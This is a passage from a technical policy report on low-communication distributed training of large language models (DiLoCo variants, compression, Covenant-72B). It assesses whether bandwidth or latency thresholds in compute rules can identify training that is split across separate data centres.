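and takes 20 bits. The compression ratio c, the size at 16 bits per parameter divided by the size sent, is 4.

This coarse rounding turns −0.7 into −0.5, but the replicas use the short code only for transmission. They run their local steps at higher precision, and the receiver adds the updates at 32 bits, so errors do not accumulate during the addition. Some rounding errors cancel across replicas and rounds. In experiments, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found no measurable harm from going from 32 bits to 4.

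Simple rounding can compress updates only so far before the loss rises sharply. When the Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09 per cent, 2-bit updates by 32 per cent and 1-bit updates by 83 per cent.

### Sending only the largest entries

Sparsification leaves most of the numbers out. Under top-k sparsification, the replica sends only the k entries furthest from zero. With k = 2, the five-number vector becomes

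(0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0)

The replica must also send the positions of these entries. Identifying one of five positions takes 3 bits, so two 16-bit values and their positions take 38 bits. If the replica also quantises the two values to 2 bits each, the values take 4 bits and the positions still take 6, so positions make up most of the message.

A better code can record the positions in fewer bits. There are only ten ways to choose two positions out of five, so a 4-bit number can identify any choice. Sarfi and colleagues apply the same idea after dividing the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picking the largest entries in each block. Encoded separately, each position in a block takes 12 bits. When 128 entries are sent per block, about 3 per cent of the total, the theoretical minimum is 6.3 bits per position, and their code uses 6.6. With a 2-bit value, each entry sent takes 8.6 bits.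 That averages 0.27 bits for every parameter in the model, a compression ratio of about 60.

Dropping entries loses information, though. The three small numbers in the example together hold a real part of what the replica learned, and the other replicas never receive it. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues tried top-k on DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients and found that it performed significantly worse than lowering the precision.

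### Error feedback

With error feedback, a replica keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next pseudo-gradient. If a parameter gets a small update in the same direction every round, its unsent remainder grows until it is among the k largest and the replica sends it.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: pseudo-gradient | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
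| Sent | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Carried forward | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Round 2: new pseudo-gradient | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| With the remainder added | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sent | 0 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Carried forward | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

*Top-k sparsification with k = 2 and full error feedback.*

The second entry was −0.2 in both rounds, too small to send on its own. With error feedback, the replica adds the two values and sends −0.4 in the second round. After two rounds, the second and third entries have arrived in full, and the last row shows the amounts still unsent for the others. Error feedback also corrects rounding. If the replica had rounded the 0.9 to 1 before sending it, it would have carried −0.1 forward.

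### How SparseLoCo joins compression to local steps

Sarfi and colleagues added top-k and error feedback to DiLoCo without changing anything else, and the model became much worse as they sent fewer entries. They suspect the outer momentum is the cause. Once a replica has sent a large entry, momentum repeats it in every later round at a slowly declining strength, so the few entries sent come to dominate the updates.

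Their method, SparseLoCo, removes the outer momentum and lets error feedback do its job. Each replica i keeps a remainder eᵢ. After its H local steps, it adds the new pseudo-gradient, sends a compressed part sᵢ, and subtracts what it has sent:

eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = quantise(top-k(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

The sites then average the sᵢ and subtract α times the average from the shared parameters. The first line has the same form as DiLoCo's momentum, m ← βm + Δ, but each replica keeps its own total and removes the part it has sent. Sarfi and colleagues set β to 0.95, so unsent remainders fade by 5 per cent per round.

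They tested whether such a local total can replace the shared one. When each replica kept its own momentum and the sites averaged the results, the loss was 2.759, against 2.760 for ordinary DiLoCo. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, so the losses should match. When each replica also deleted the largest 25 per cent of its total after every round, as top-k with error feedback would, the loss was 2.761. Momentum is evidently still useful without its largest entries.

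For the model with 512 million parameters, a SparseLoCo replica sent 17 megabytes every 15 steps. Synchronous training would have sent a 16-bit gradient of 1.02 gigabytes at every step. SparseLoCo therefore cut traffic roughly 900-fold, and its loss was 2.70, against 2.69 for synchronous training. Rounding values to 2 bits did no visible harm here, although it had failed in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments. Error feedback probably accounts for much of the difference, but the two groups also used different models and rounding schemes.

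Adding local steps makes compression less effective, because each pseudo-gradient then contains information from more text and a replica has to send more of its entries to convey it. In the same model, the best share of entries to send was about 3 per cent at H = 15 but 25 per cent at H = 100. At 25 per cent, a simple list marking which entries are present takes 1 bit per parameter and the values take another 0.5, so c is only about 11. If those shares held for the 100-billion-parameter example, raising H from 15 to 100 would cut average traffic by less than a fifth, from 0.18 to 0.15 Gbit/s.

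Sparse updates also change how the sites exchange data. Different replicas choose different entries, so the sum of their messages has more non-zero entries than any single message, and a ring all-reduce loses part of its advantage. Each replica can instead collect all the messages and add them up locally. In one deployment, each participant uploaded its message once to cloud storage and downloaded everyone else's. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest use of the method so far, in which participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections.

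### Average and peak demand

The average follows from the rate for synchronous training at 16 bits. Compression makes each exchange c times smaller, and local steps make exchanges H times rarer, so

average rate = synchronous rate ÷ (H × c)

For the two sites, this is 160 ÷ (100 × 4) = 0.4 Gbit/s. Over the 250,000-step run, each site sends 2,500 updates of 50 gigabytes, or 125 terabytes in total, compared with 50 petabytes under synchronous training.

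The traffic rate with local updates and compression rises in proportion to the synchronous rate. Two data centres with 60,000 H100-equivalents each, a hundred times the computing power of the sites in the example, would average 40 Gbit/s if they still processed 4 million tokens per site per step. The sparse model discussed earlier, with 18 parameters for every active one, would need about 7 Gbit/s on the original two sites. The formula also assumes an all-reduce, in which no site sends more than two full updates. If M sites instead pass complete compressed messages around a ring, each sends M − 1 of them. That is the same amount as in an all-reduce with two sites, but ten times as much with 20.

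The link may have to carry far more than the average while an exchange is under way. Let τ be the number of steps that the sites allow for the exchange. Then

peak rate = synchronous rate ÷ (τ × c)

If the update has to arrive within one 10-second step, the two sites need 160 ÷ (1 × 4) = 40 Gbit/s for those 10 seconds and nothing for the other 990 seconds of the interval. If they can spread it over the whole interval of 100 steps, they need only 0.4 Gbit/s, and the peak equals the average. The formula for the peak does not include H, so lengthening the interval makes the bursts less frequent without making them smaller. This is why both the Streaming and the Decoupled DiLoCo papers point out that the original DiLoCo left peak bandwidth unchanged.

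Sites need the peak rate only to avoid pausing for each exchange. With a slower link, they can pause and lose little computing time. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, the accelerators would compute for 1,000 seconds and pause for 40, so they would be busy 96 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent with synchronous training.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peak and removes most of the waiting. It combines 4-bit updates with two changes to the schedule.

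The first change is to divide the model into fragments and exchange them in turn. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues use fragments of three layers each. With two fragments and H = 100, the replicas would exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 local steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is the same, but each exchange is half as large.

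The second change is to keep training while a fragment is in transit. A replica computes the fragment's pseudo-gradient, sends it in the background and continues its local steps. When the average arrives τ steps later, the replica applies the outer optimiser to the last shared version of the fragment. Its own copy has changed in the meantime, so it mixes the two versions, for example by taking the mean. The drawback is that the incoming update is based on parameters from τ steps ago. In tests with delays of up to 20 steps, the loss rose by less than 0.2 per cent for delays of up to 10. The paper recommends a delay of no more than 5 steps, because longer delays brought little further gain in speed.

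That limit rules out the simplest way of spreading an update over the interval, which is to send all of it slowly and apply it 100 steps late. Fragments achieve the same flow with short delays. Suppose the two sites divide the model into 20 equal fragments and exchange one every five steps. A fragment has 5 billion parameters and takes 20 billion bits. If it has five steps, or 50 seconds, to arrive, the link carries a steady 0.4 Gbit/s, and no fragment is more than five steps late. With F fragments, the peak rate becomes

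peak rate = synchronous rate ÷ (F × τ × c)

as long as F × τ is no larger than H. When the two are equal, one transfer ends as the next begins and the traffic is level.

| Schedule for the two sites | Sent per exchange | Time allowed | Average | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 16 bits | 1,600 Gbit | 10 s | 160 Gbit/s | 160 Gbit/s |
| H = 100, 16 bits, whole update | 1,600 Gbit | 10 s | 1.6 Gbit/s | 160 Gbit/s |
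| H = 100, 4 bits, whole update | 400 Gbit | 10 s | 0.4 Gbit/s | 40 Gbit/s |
| The same, with five steps to arrive | 400 Gbit | 50 s | 0.4 Gbit/s | 8 Gbit/s |
| H = 100, 4 bits, 20 fragments | 20 Gbit | 10 s | 0.4 Gbit/s | 2 Gbit/s |
| The same, with five steps to arrive | 20 Gbit | 50 s | 0.4 Gbit/s | 0.4 Gbit/s |

*Rates are per site in each direction. The peak assumes a constant speed during each transfer.*

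The setup in the fourth row may not work in practice. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports an attempt to use the five-step delay without fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With H = 100, training broke down after about 900 steps. With H = 30 and the outer learning rate from the Streaming DiLoCo paper, it broke down after about 500 steps. The researchers, who had checked the details of their version with the original authors, conclude that exchanging the model in fragments is crucial for tolerating stale updates.

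Douillard, Donchev and colleagues simulated how fast a link each method needs. Their case is close to the running example, with 100 billion parameters, steps of 4.9 seconds and H = 100. To keep the accelerators busy 95 per cent of the time, data-parallel training needed about 391 Gbit/s and the original DiLoCo needed 49. Adding fragments reduced this to 11, adding background transfer to 5.2, and adding 4-bit updates to 1.1. The formula gives an average of 0.8 Gbit/s for the last case, so the complete method needs a link close to the slowest that could carry its data. The simulation covers only the link between data centres, not delays inside them.

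Fragments of equal size keep the traffic level. If whole layers serve as fragments, some steps can send a lot and others nothing, because layers differ in size and a model may have fewer layers than the interval has steps. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team therefore sorts the model's blocks of parameters by size and always adds the next one to the smallest fragment. This makes the largest fragment at most a third larger than in the best possible split, and it did not noticeably change the quality of the model. Fragments also work with sparse updates. When Sarfi and colleagues divided a 1-billion-parameter model into three fragments, peak traffic fell to a third and the loss stayed the same.

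### Decoupled DiLoCo

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, every replica must still reach the same step and contribute before the average is complete, so a slow or broken site holds up the rest. Engineers call this synchronisation point a barrier. Early experiments suggested that not every replica had to contribute to every average. When Douillard, Feng and colleagues made each replica miss half of its exchanges at random, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.1 per cent.

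Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in April 2026, replaces the barrier with a quorum. Each replica, here called a learner, trains at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared parameters and the state of the outer optimiser. The exchange of one fragment goes like this:

1. After every local step, each learner reports to the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
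2. When a fragment's turn comes, the syncer waits until at least K learners have reported. K is the quorum.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for others. This is the grace window.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, merges their versions and applies the outer optimiser.
5. It sends the new version to all learners, and each overwrites its own copy when the new one arrives.

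Learners never stop to wait for the syncer or for each other. If one of them fails, the others go on without it.

The grace window uses time left over in the schedule. In the team's experiments, each fragment had two steps to complete its exchange, or 20 seconds if a step takes 10. If gathering the quorum took 3 seconds and the transfer took 9, the syncer could use most of the remaining 8 seconds to let slower learners join. With a quorum of one and no window, the syncer often merged an update from a single learner, and the resulting model was clearly worse. Adding the window produced a model that matched one from a run that waited for all eight learners.

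Because learners may have done different amounts of work, the syncer weights each contribution by

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by the number of tokens per step, both in millions. The step size is included because smaller batches give noisier updates. A learner that has processed 96 million tokens in 24 steps gets a weight of 96 × 4 = 384. One that ran at half speed and took 12 steps of the same size gets 48 × 4 = 192. One that lost half of its accelerators and took 24 steps of half the size gets 48 × 2 = 96.

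For most of the model, the syncer also averages the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately. This avoids the shrinkage that plain averaging causes, because the result is as long as a typical contribution however many learners take part.

The experiments used 24 fragments and H = 24, so the learners exchanged one fragment at every step. With 4-bit updates, the same schedule would average 160 ÷ (24 × 4), or about 1.7 Gbit/s, between the two sites. Each fragment has two steps to arrive and a new one starts at every step, so two are always in transit and traffic stays nearly constant. A longer interval would reduce the average further.

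The accelerators of different learners normally exchange data only through the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, without accelerators, and has one part per learner. If each part is at the same site as its learner, the main traffic between sites is the exchange among these parts. However, a learner that returns after a long failure copies the current state of the model directly from another learner. In the example, the parameters alone would come to 1.6 trillion bits at 16 bits each, and copying them over a 0.4 Gbit/s link would take more than an hour.

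## How well does training across distant sites work?

Cutting the traffic between sites is useful only if the accelerators rarely sit idle and the finished model is nearly as good as one trained synchronously. Idle time is easy to assess from compute utilisation, the share of time that accelerators spend computing, which engineers can measure on a real link or calculate for a hypothetical one. Measuring the effect on quality requires a second run with the same data and amount of computation but an exchange at every step. Few organisations can afford to train a large model twice, so the best-controlled evidence comes from small models.

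### Early runs

The original 2023 DiLoCo experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. Eight replicas exchanged pseudo-gradients every 500 steps, and Epoch AI describes the resulting drop in performance as small. These experiments tested the algorithm rather than any particular communications network.

In 2024 Prime Intellect used DiLoCo over the public internet to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. According to *Covenant-72B*, up to 14 participants with eight H100s each took 100 local steps over about 38 minutes, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. Compute utilisation was therefore about 82 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Meta's Llama-2-7B, a smaller model trained in a data centre on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7 per cent. The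 two models were trained on different text, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap DiLoCo caused.

### Model size, replicas and interval

Charles, Teston and colleagues carried out the main study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They fitted scaling laws, curves that relate a model's loss to its size, and found that DiLoCo's loss falls as predictably as data-parallel training's. Developers need this predictability because they choose most settings for large models by experimenting on small ones. With a single replica, DiLoCo reached a lower loss than data-parallel training. It also worked best with larger batches than data-parallel training did, whatever the number of replicas. These advantages held across model sizes, training lengths and synchronisation frequencies.

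Adding replicas makes the result worse. From the study's tables, Epoch AI calculates that going from one replica to eight does as much harm as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Its simple extrapolation is that 10,000 replicas would need six times as much computation as centralised training to reach the same performance. The curve behind that estimate is

extra compute factor ≈ M^0.195

where M is the number of replicas. It gives 1.14 for two sites and 1.8 for 20. Since the curve runs through a single measured ratio, its values beyond eight replicas are little more than guesses. The starting point is also DiLoCo with one replica, which is better than data-parallel training, so the penalty relative to data-parallel training is probably smaller.

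A longer interval also makes the model worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the more the replicas drift, the less closely their averaged pseudo-gradient matches the direction synchronous training would have taken. A developer with a slow link can therefore exchange rarely, which lowers the model's quality, or exchange more often with heavier compression. INTELLECT-1 took the first approach, and the largest run since then took the second.

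### Covenant-72B

In March 2026 the company Covenant AI and the research institute Mila published a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could join. A blockchain protocol rewarded participants whose updates lowered the model's loss.

Each participant held one replica and used SparseLoCo. After every 30 local steps, it sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to 0.22 bits per parameter, a compression ratio of about 73 relative to 16 bits per parameter. The team's figure of 146 appears to be relative to 32 bits.

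With 20 participants, each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so utilisation was 94.5 per cent. Synchronous training would have required each participant to send about 55 Gbit/s to keep the same pace. With SparseLoCo, each participant sent one update of about 2 gigabytes per round and received 19 from the others. Averaged over the 21-minute round, that is roughly 12 Mbit/s out and 235 Mbit/s in.

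The link speeds that produced the 70-second figure are less clear. *Covenant-72B* gives per-node limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. At those speeds, uploading one update takes 143 seconds, and downloading the other 19 updates takes about ten minutes. The limits would fit the 70 seconds if they applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, giving the participant 4 Gbit/s for downloads. The run therefore probably needed a good business connection during exchanges, even though its average traffic was close to what a household connection could handle.

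The team compared the result with two models of similar size trained in data centres, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama-2-70B.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
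| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent, before any training on instructions.*

Covenant-72B clearly performs at a similar level to the other two models, which rules out a severe loss of quality. But the comparison does not rule out a moderate penalty, even one equivalent to losing a third of the computation, because the three models used different data and training recipes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text.

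The run also had problems that a smaller test might not have revealed. The loss stopped improving after about 110,000 local steps, until the team cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round and the protocol accepted 16.9, so about three in ten updates went unused. This waste comes from letting strangers take part, so it would not affect a company training across its own sites.

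### Decoupled DiLoCo against data-parallel training

Google's experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo, the version in which no replica waits for the others, provide the controlled comparison that Covenant-72B lacks. Google trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens with both methods, using eight learners and H = 24 for Decoupled DiLoCo.

| Model and training tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: Decoupled | Images: data-parallel | Images: Decoupled |
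|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion, 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion, 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion, 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion, 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

*Average scores on seven text and seven image benchmarks, without simulated failures.*

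The text scores differ by less than one point in every row. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse in the three shorter runs and slightly better in the two longer ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* concludes that the method matches data-parallel training and does better relative to it as scale increases. The first conclusion fits the table well. The second is plausible for longer training, but the differences are about as large as ones the team attributes to noise elsewhere.

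Sparse models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters gave similar results. Increasing the number of learners from 8 to 16 on the smallest model left the text score unchanged but lowered the image score from 37.6 to 33.6. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this drop.

### Simulated links and failures

The same team simulated how much bandwidth its method would need. In one case, eight data centres train a model with 5 billion parameters, and each step takes one second. To keep the accelerators busy 95 per cent of the time, data-parallel training needs 198 Gbit/s. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s with 16-bit updates and 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit updates.

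The last figure, 0.84 Gbit/s, looks too low. With H = 24, as in the team's experiments, each data centre would send 1.75 × 5 billion × 4 bits, or 35 Gbit, every 24 seconds, which averages about 1.5 Gbit/s. The simulation may have treated the two fragments in transit as if each could use the link's full bandwidth. Even at 1.5 Gbit/s, the method would need less than a hundredth of the bandwidth of data-parallel training.

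Another simulation measured how hardware failures affect goodput, the share of a cluster's time spent on useful training steps. The team assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data-parallel training, which stops at every failure, achieved a goodput of 27 per cent. An elastic version that carries on with fewer chips achieved 58 per cent. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners achieved 88 per cent, because a failure interrupts only one learner.

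The team chose a harsh failure rate and used only thousands of real chips, so these percentages are not forecasts for an actual cluster. They also don't measure the effect of distance, since the eight learners could all be in one building. A developer might therefore adopt local updates to cope with failures and later find that the same software can train across several cities.

### A real run across four regions

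The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across the US Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. The links between the regions ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s (Google DeepMind, 2026). The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in one data centre, because each exchange finished within a single training step.

Data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower because each learner has to send 336 Gbit at every step, at 16 bits per parameter. That takes between one and three minutes at those speeds. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large data-parallel run would arrange for more bandwidth in advance.

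For this model the team reports speed but no benchmark scores, so the evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo preserves quality comes from different runs than the evidence that it works over real long-distance links. Distance itself probably would not affect quality, because the learners perform the same calculations wherever they are. Longer delays could still affect it if updates arrived more steps late than in the quality tests.

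Sites do not need matching hardware. The team tested the grace window on two kinds of TPU whose speeds differed by 18 per cent, with further random variation added. Waiting for every learner reduced goodput to 84 per cent, while the grace window kept all of them busy. In another test, four learners trained throughout and up to 12 more joined when spare capacity became available. This cut the training time to 62 per cent of the original, against 80 per cent for data-parallel training with the same additions. The accelerators training a model can therefore change from hour to hour.

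### Fitting a replica into one site

With DiLoCo and its successors, each site needs enough memory to train a complete replica. By Avesani and colleagues' rule of thumb, the 100-billion-parameter model in the running example needs 0.8 to 2 terabytes, the memory of about 10 to 25 H100s. Covenant-72B's participants, with eight B200s each, were close to the minimum for their model. They moved the error-feedback remainder out of GPU memory during the local steps and swapped it with the optimiser's data for each exchange.

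Small sites cannot hold a replica of a very large model. One replica of a model with 72 trillion parameters, the size that Epoch AI considers for a future run, would need some 3,000 to 8,000 of today's leading GPUs. A developer therefore could not use data parallelism between rooms to spread such a run over hundreds of rooms with a few dozen GPUs each.

Pipeline parallelism gets around the memory limit, but local steps do not reduce its traffic, since every micro-batch produces new activations to send. The problem is easier with larger models. If a layer becomes twice as wide, each token's activations double in size while the computation roughly quadruples, leaving more time for each transfer. Pluralis Research has also developed a way to restrict activations so they take up to 100 times less space. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has used it for decentralised training of a model with 8 billion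 parameters and another with 7.5 billion, the latter on a network of volunteers. These models are about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B, so splitting replicas over slow links is the less proven approach.

### Reinforcement learning

After learning from text, many recent models go through reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This stage suits slow links because generating the attempts takes much of the computation and needs no gradient exchange. The machines that generate attempts receive new parameters from time to time and send back text.

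These machines can also work with a slightly outdated model, often two to five steps behind, so they need not wait for each update. Prime Intellect used this arrangement for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters and used more than 800 nodes. The generating machines used about four times as much computing power as those that updated the parameters. In December 2025, Epoch AI called INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised run of its kind. It is unclear how to count the generating machines, because their results shape the model but they never compute a gradient.

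### Synchronous training over dedicated fibre

A company with enough money can buy the bandwidth to keep exchanging gradients at every step. The result is mathematically the same as training in a single data centre, with no penalty for drift. The hypothetical 23-site run from the first section is Epoch AI's estimate of what this would take at 10 gigawatts, more power than any US power plant can supply.

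The design places data centres near gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States that each have roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and links the sites in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. The data centres would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, which could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days. That is about 100 times as many as Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, but only 4 trillion would process any given token.

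The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. Epoch AI assumes 1.1 billion tokens per step, so training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Each exchange can take up to about a quarter of a second without lengthening the run by more than 5 per cent. The design's exchange takes roughly 0.22 seconds, which is within that limit, but it needs 6 million Gbit/s between neighbouring sites in each direction, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

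The network is still cheap relative to the data centres it connects. It would cost about $410 million ($290 million to lay the fibre and $120 million for the switches), compared with roughly $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

The batch size is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research on smaller models, and DeepSeek's V3 used at most 63 million tokens per step. If batches could not grow beyond that, each step would last 0.27 seconds and the exchange would nearly double the training time. More bandwidth would help, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time alone would still add 9 per cent. Local updates could help in that case, and would also reduce the bandwidth needed. With H = 100 and 4-bit updates, each site in the original design would send an average of about 1,100 Gbit/s instead of 460,000.

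Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough power. Separate sites add points of failure, complicate the software and require permits from several authorities.

Laboratories have said little about how far they have taken training across distant sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several buildings, which Epoch AI believes were close together. In a separate analysis of power demand, Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple data centre campuses. Microsoft has described a network meant for training across "multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions", including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Given these reports and NVIDIA's trial between two sites 1,000 km apart, multi-site training is probably an established practice at the largest companies. The reports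 do not include the link speeds, the time lost or the synchronisation interval, so outsiders cannot tell whether any leading model has used local updates.

### The gap to frontier training

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, counting six per parameter per token. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, roughly 1,000 times as many. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If that pace has continued, the largest training runs of autumn 2026 use about seven times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

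The gap in computing speed is similar. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B was about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But the batch sizes and times the Covenant-72B team later published work out to about 8 × 10^16 operations per second with 20 participants, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for the network. On that basis, the leading data centre was more than 3,000 times faster.

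The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, faster than that used in frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030, because the organisers would have to find the hardware. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Epoch AI thinks today's decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 and does not expect bandwidth to be the limiting factor.

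The 1,000-fold gap therefore reflects how much hardware volunteers and small companies can gather. It does not limit a company or government that already owns several large data centres and wants to train across them with little traffic. However, it is not yet known whether quality holds up at frontier scale. The largest model in Google's controlled comparisons had 9 billion parameters. Covenant-72B had 72 billion, but no equivalent model was trained synchronously for comparison. 0G Labs, a developer of decentralised AI software, has adapted DiLoCo for a model with 107 billion parameters on separate clusters, but the model's size is not evidence of its quality. No published run has combined local updates with a sparse model of a trillion parameters or more, or with sites of 100,000 accelerators each. The trend with model size is encouraging, but the penalty for using more than 16 replicas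 is uncertain.

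## Can a bandwidth or latency threshold identify joint training?

A threshold can identify joint training only if joint training needs a faster connection than unrelated machines usually have. Synchronous training between two large sites mostly meets this condition. Local-update training does not, because its traffic fits through ordinary business connections and can be lighter than routine file copying.

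### Five thresholds applied to the running example

The two sites in the running example have 600 H100-equivalents each and train a dense model with 100 billion parameters. Suppose a rule counts them as one system if the link between them is faster than a threshold, and the developer has installed the slowest link that can carry the run's average traffic. The table covers five thresholds: the Commerce Department's 300 Gbit/s, the executive order's 100 Gbit/s, the 25 Gbit/s in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and two lower values.

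| Threshold | Joint training it catches | Joint training it misses | Unrelated machines it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Gbit/s | Tensor parallelism (49,000); synchronous training of a sparse model (2,900) | Synchronous training of the dense model (160); pipeline parallelism (128); all local-update training | Different customers' servers on a cloud provider's 400 Gbit/s network |
| 100 Gbit/s | The above, plus synchronous training of the dense model and pipeline parallelism | All local-update training | The above, plus servers on 200 Gbit/s networks |
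| 25 Gbit/s | The same as at 100 | All local-update training | The above, plus servers on 100 Gbit/s networks |
| 1 Gbit/s | The above, plus local updates for the sparse model (7) and uncompressed local updates for the dense model (1.6) | Local updates for the dense model at 4 bits (0.4) or with SparseLoCo (0.18) | The above, plus organisations with 10 Gbit/s internet service |
| 0.1 Gbit/s | Every form listed here | Local-update training at much smaller sites | The above, plus homes with fast uploads |

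*Average traffic per site in Gbit/s in brackets. The sparse model has 18 parameters for every active one and sends 4-bit updates. Local-update runs exchange every 100 steps, or every 15 with SparseLoCo.*

A threshold of 300 Gbit/s misses plain synchronous training of a dense model, which should be the easiest case to identify. A threshold of 100 Gbit/s catches it. Lowering the threshold to 25 Gbit/s catches nothing more in this example, because methods that exchange data at every step use far more bandwidth than those that do not.

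The simulations by Douillard and colleagues show the same gap for smaller models. To reach 95 per cent utilisation, synchronous training needed 222 Gbit/s for a model with 1 billion parameters and 268 Gbit/s for one with 10 billion, so a threshold of 300 Gbit/s would not have detected either run. Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 2.0 and 1.4 Gbit/s respectively. The researchers also simulated DeepSeek's V3, a sparse model with 671 billion parameters. Streaming DiLoCo came close to full utilisation at 4 Gbit/s, while synchronous training needed about 1,000 Gbit/s.

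A threshold of 1 Gbit/s would cover ordinary internet connections such as the 10 Gbit/s services mentioned earlier and the faster lines between providers. If the rule also kept the word "transitively" from the American texts, every organisation with such a connection could belong to one worldwide system. The 25 Gbit/s threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft avoids this, but the local-update training in the example needs far less bandwidth.

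A threshold of 100 Mbit/s would include some households. Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload, 60 Mbit/s, is below it, but faster home connections exceed it. Training over such links is possible, but it leaves accelerators idle or reduces the model's quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that, for eight replicas with links of 100 Mbit/s, the accelerators were busy 36 per cent of the time with an exchange every 100 steps. An exchange every 1,000 steps raised that to 85 per cent, but perplexity rose from 18.65 to 28.17, a large loss of quality.

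### The overlap with ordinary copying

A rule based on the traffic itself could exclude connections that carry little, but some traffic unrelated to joint training is just as heavy.

A developer might train a model at one site and send a copy of its weights every hour to a second site, where staff test the model or customers use it. The second site computes no gradients and does nothing else that changes the model, so the two sites are not training together. If the model has 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one copy is 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes, and sending one every hour takes an average of 0.44 Gbit/s.

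In the joint run with H = 100 and 4-bit updates, each site sends 50 gigabytes every 1,000 seconds, which is 180 gigabytes an hour, or 0.4 Gbit/s. Over the 29 days of the run, this adds up to 125 terabytes, compared with 139 terabytes for the hourly copying. Any threshold on average traffic that is low enough to catch the joint run therefore also catches the copying, even if traffic is averaged over the whole run.

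Backups can produce the same average traffic with fewer transfers. A full checkpoint contains both the parameters and the optimiser's data. Douillard and colleagues count 12 bytes per parameter for the two together at 32-bit precision, which is 1.2 terabytes for this model. Sending one checkpoint to another site every six hours also averages 0.44 Gbit/s.

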